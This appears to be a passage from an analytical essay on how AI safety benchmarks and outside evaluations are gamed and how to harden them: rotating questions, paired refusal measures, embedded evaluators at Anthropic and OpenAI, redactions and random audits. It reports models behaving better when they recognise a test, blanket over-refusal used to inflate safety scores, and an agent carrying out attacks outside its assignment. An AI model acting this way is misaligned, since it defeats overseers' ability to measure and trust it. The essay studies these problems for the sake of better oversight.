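A private set of test questions that the evaluator regularly replaces is the closest AI equivalent to the unpredictable speed camera. Yu and colleagues suggest getting new questions from programs that turn known attack prompts into more complex variants, and from outsiders who receive credit for submitting attacks they have found to a benchmark with numbered versions. New questions can change the results considerably, as the comparison between *SSP-Bench* and older safety tests showed, though this doesn't prove that anyone had gamed the older tests.

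Test questions are hard to keep private because an evaluator who tests a model on the developer's own servers sends the developer every question. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Desai and colleagues could spot the faulty bAbI puzzles only because they had the questions. One compromise, following Bevan and Hood's principle of openness in retrospect, is to publish the questions after retiring them. But the new questions must then differ enough from the old ones, which they did not in Texas's school tests, or developers can use the old ones to train for them.

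Another option is to publish a large pool of test items and draw each test from it at random. Suppose a pool contains 10,000 harmful requests, each test uses 500, and a model refuses 80% of the pool. Its developer then trains it on 500 of the requests, so that it refuses all of those and still refuses 80% of the rest. The model would score 100% on a fixed test of those 500 requests, but only about 81% on a random draw, which would include about 25 of them. The developer could train on the entire pool, but if the pool is varied enough, that might come close to teaching the model to refuse harmful requests in general.

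Drawing questions at random adds noise to the scores. With 500 questions, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, and two equally safe models that answer different draws could differ by five points. Giving every model in a round the same questions makes comparisons within that round more precise, but scores from different rounds remain harder to compare.

Evaluators can also use a second test that nobody has prepared for, as Klein and colleagues recommended for schools. AISI's hacking simulation in effect served as such a test for GPT-6 Astra, and it recorded attacks outside the model's assignment, which OpenAI's own test had not recorded. A test like this loses some of its value once developers start preparing for it, so someone has to keep funding new ones.

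### Results that are harder to inflate

Some gaming improves one result but worsens another, so publishing both results together exposes it. For example, a model that refuses nearly everything can get a high average on HELM Safety. If HELM published refusals of harmful and harmless requests side by side, readers would see that the model refused both.

The same method can reveal whether a model behaves better because it recognises a test. Developers could publish results with and without a line telling the model it is in a benchmark, as peralice did for Claude Fable 5.2.

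But a pair of measures prevents only the trade-off its designers thought of. The English eye hospital would have looked much worse if the government had published waits for follow-up appointments next to waits for new patients, but nobody had set a target for follow-ups. Similarly, a developer could do well on both refusal tests while neglecting how its model behaves on long tasks.

Scoring each kind of behaviour separately would also make some gaming easier to see. If a developer blocks HarmBench's copyrighted texts, the copyright score will jump while the chemical weapons score stays the same. This is another reason to consider each behaviour separately, as Stewart and colleagues advise.

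Separate scores need margins of error even more than an average does, because each depends on fewer questions. A model that passes 80% of HarmBench's 398 usable questions probably has a true pass rate between 76% and 84%. If it passes 80% of the 25 harassment questions, the true rate could be from about 61% to 91%. Yu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks typically report a single figure without a margin of error. More scores also give developers more results to choose from, so reporting separate scores works best when someone else decides which ones they must publish.

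### More realistic tests

Realistic tests are harder for a model to game. Real conversations, like those used in OpenAI's simulations, give a model fewer signs that it is being tested, but outsiders don't have access to OpenAI's conversations. Newer models are better at noticing fake settings, so evaluators have to keep updating the realistic settings as well as the questions.

The timing of tests also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model, shortly before release, comes too late for some of the worst risks. A final test also can't show whether the developer's monitoring covers every place where it uses the model. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it wanted to become an embedded evaluator, meaning one that works inside the developer's offices and systems. But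 the Hugging Face attack is a good example of such a risk, because it arose much earlier in development and a test before public release would have missed it.

### Who could fill the audit hole?

Better test questions don't help much if a developer discards bad results. To detect this, an auditor needs records that outsiders normally can't see, such as how many model versions the developer tested and which results it didn't report.

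A small random audit can still be useful. Suppose a developer publishes 100 test results and has altered five of them. An auditor who repeats 20 tests at random has a 68% chance of including at least one of the altered five. If the developer knows in advance which 20 the auditor will repeat, it can alter five others, and the chance falls to zero.

Government institutes such as AISI don't need developers' money, but they need developers' cooperation to test unreleased models. The European Commission has more power because the EU's AI Act lets it evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts, and fine a company that refuses access. In the United States, an Illinois law, SB 315, will require annual audits from 2028.

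The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the accord encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The article says it is still unclear who will fund these evaluators, how much access they will get and whom they will report to.

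### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to bring in independent evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same, with "employee-like access". Anthropic announced its first arrangement on October 15. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have offices and equipment at the company and roughly the same access to its systems as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly object to them.

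Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's rights after that review.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16. It names METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit lab Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. The table compares three of the arrangements.

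| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI approves which employees Apollo can talk to | Selected models and records; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Limits on publishing | Narrowly defined redactions | Redactions; what employees say needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | Redactions; no results on models used only inside OpenAI |

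Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges these limits and says that the access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will also give its full, unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can then act on evidence the public can't see, although it belongs to the organisation under review.

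Critics say OpenAI has broken Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't already approved.

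In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the arrangements fall short of the promise, but he is glad that credible evaluators are doing valuable work that nobody forced OpenAI to allow. He thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

The restrictions on talking to staff are especially worrying given Bevan and Hood's point about tip-offs. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could discourage anyone with bad news. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, and two of them believe it was for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says all three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. CNBC quotes one of those two employees as saying that former colleagues are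 afraid to speak.

### How independent are they?

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits the parallel isn't perfect. One important difference is that a bank can't choose its regulator, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators.

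An auditor who depends on a client's fees has a reason to avoid upsetting that client. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, though its *Featured Research* acknowledges that companies have provided access and free use of their models. Transluce isn't accepting payment for its OpenAI pilot either. But an unpaid evaluator might still soften its criticism to keep its access, and it needs other funding. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needs a viable business model.

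An "independent evaluation" can also be much lighter than one by an embedded team. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of remote access for its capability tests. METR drafted the summary for Anthropic's system card, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The summary says that METR was not trying to verify whether the model complied with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. A reader who knew only that METR had evaluated the model might assume that METR had verified this.

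Outside reviewers have nevertheless published conclusions that developers probably didn't want. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim that the catastrophic risk from AI automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider who reran the tests might have got the same scores and missed this disagreement, which is about how to interpret the evidence.

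Readers can't always check the reviewers' reasoning. From August 12 to October 29, METR studied how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and concluded that the pace was about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

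Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, because of redactions, the public has to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal. Redactions don't always matter this much. METR said that its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, left out nothing important to its conclusions beyond the omissions it noted.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster and so increase the danger. This concern is reasonable, but withholding the details also protects the company's commercial secrets. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's interpretation without making the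 evidence public.

Even good access may not be enough if evaluators have too little time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside team investigating the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI's offices. The team had so much material that it left much of the analysis to AI agents, which it considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. METR also said of a 2025 pilot review that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

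### Monitoring after release

A developer can also keep measuring a model's behaviour after release, when the setting no longer has to be simulated. For example, real conversations with GPT-5.4 showed a rise in extremist replies that OpenAI's saturated test had missed. Monitoring comes too late to protect the first people affected, and its grader may miss some harmful behaviour, but it can reveal that a test has stopped working.

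Incident reports cover some of the harm that automatic graders overlook. But a count of incidents can also be a misleading headline measure, because a company that searches harder will find more. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" at OpenAI. A developer that reported only five might be safer, or it might have worse monitoring. If developers face lawsuits and bad publicity for reporting incidents but not for failing to look for them, even Bevan and Hood's "honest triers" have a reason to look less carefully. A legal duty to report would have to use one definition of an incident for every developer and include checks on whether each developer is looking for them.

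### The case for a few simple measures

All these remedies cost money and add complexity. A large set of tests also produces false alarms. If a safe model has a 5% chance of failing each of 20 independent tests, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one. A regulator that wants to avoid punishing safe models has to make each test easier or tolerate some failures. It also needs staff who can judge which failures matter. Without such staff, the tests can become a checklist that developers complete because they must, much like the "paper safety" that Feakins and colleagues warn about.

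A few simple measures are easier to understand and act on. English ambulance services improved dramatically only after their eight-minute target became one of a few key targets. People are unlikely to feel that much pressure over an obscure figure in a long report. Requiring every developer to publish the same few results also prevents developers from filling their announcements with whichever tests their models happened to do well on.

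A headline figure can stay simple even if the checking behind it is complicated. A regulator could publish one refusal rate for harmful requests and one for harmless requests, draw new questions for each round, and send auditors to repeat a random sample of the tests. Developers would know what they had to achieve but not which questions to train on. The auditors would also need permission to investigate problems that the two rates don't measure.
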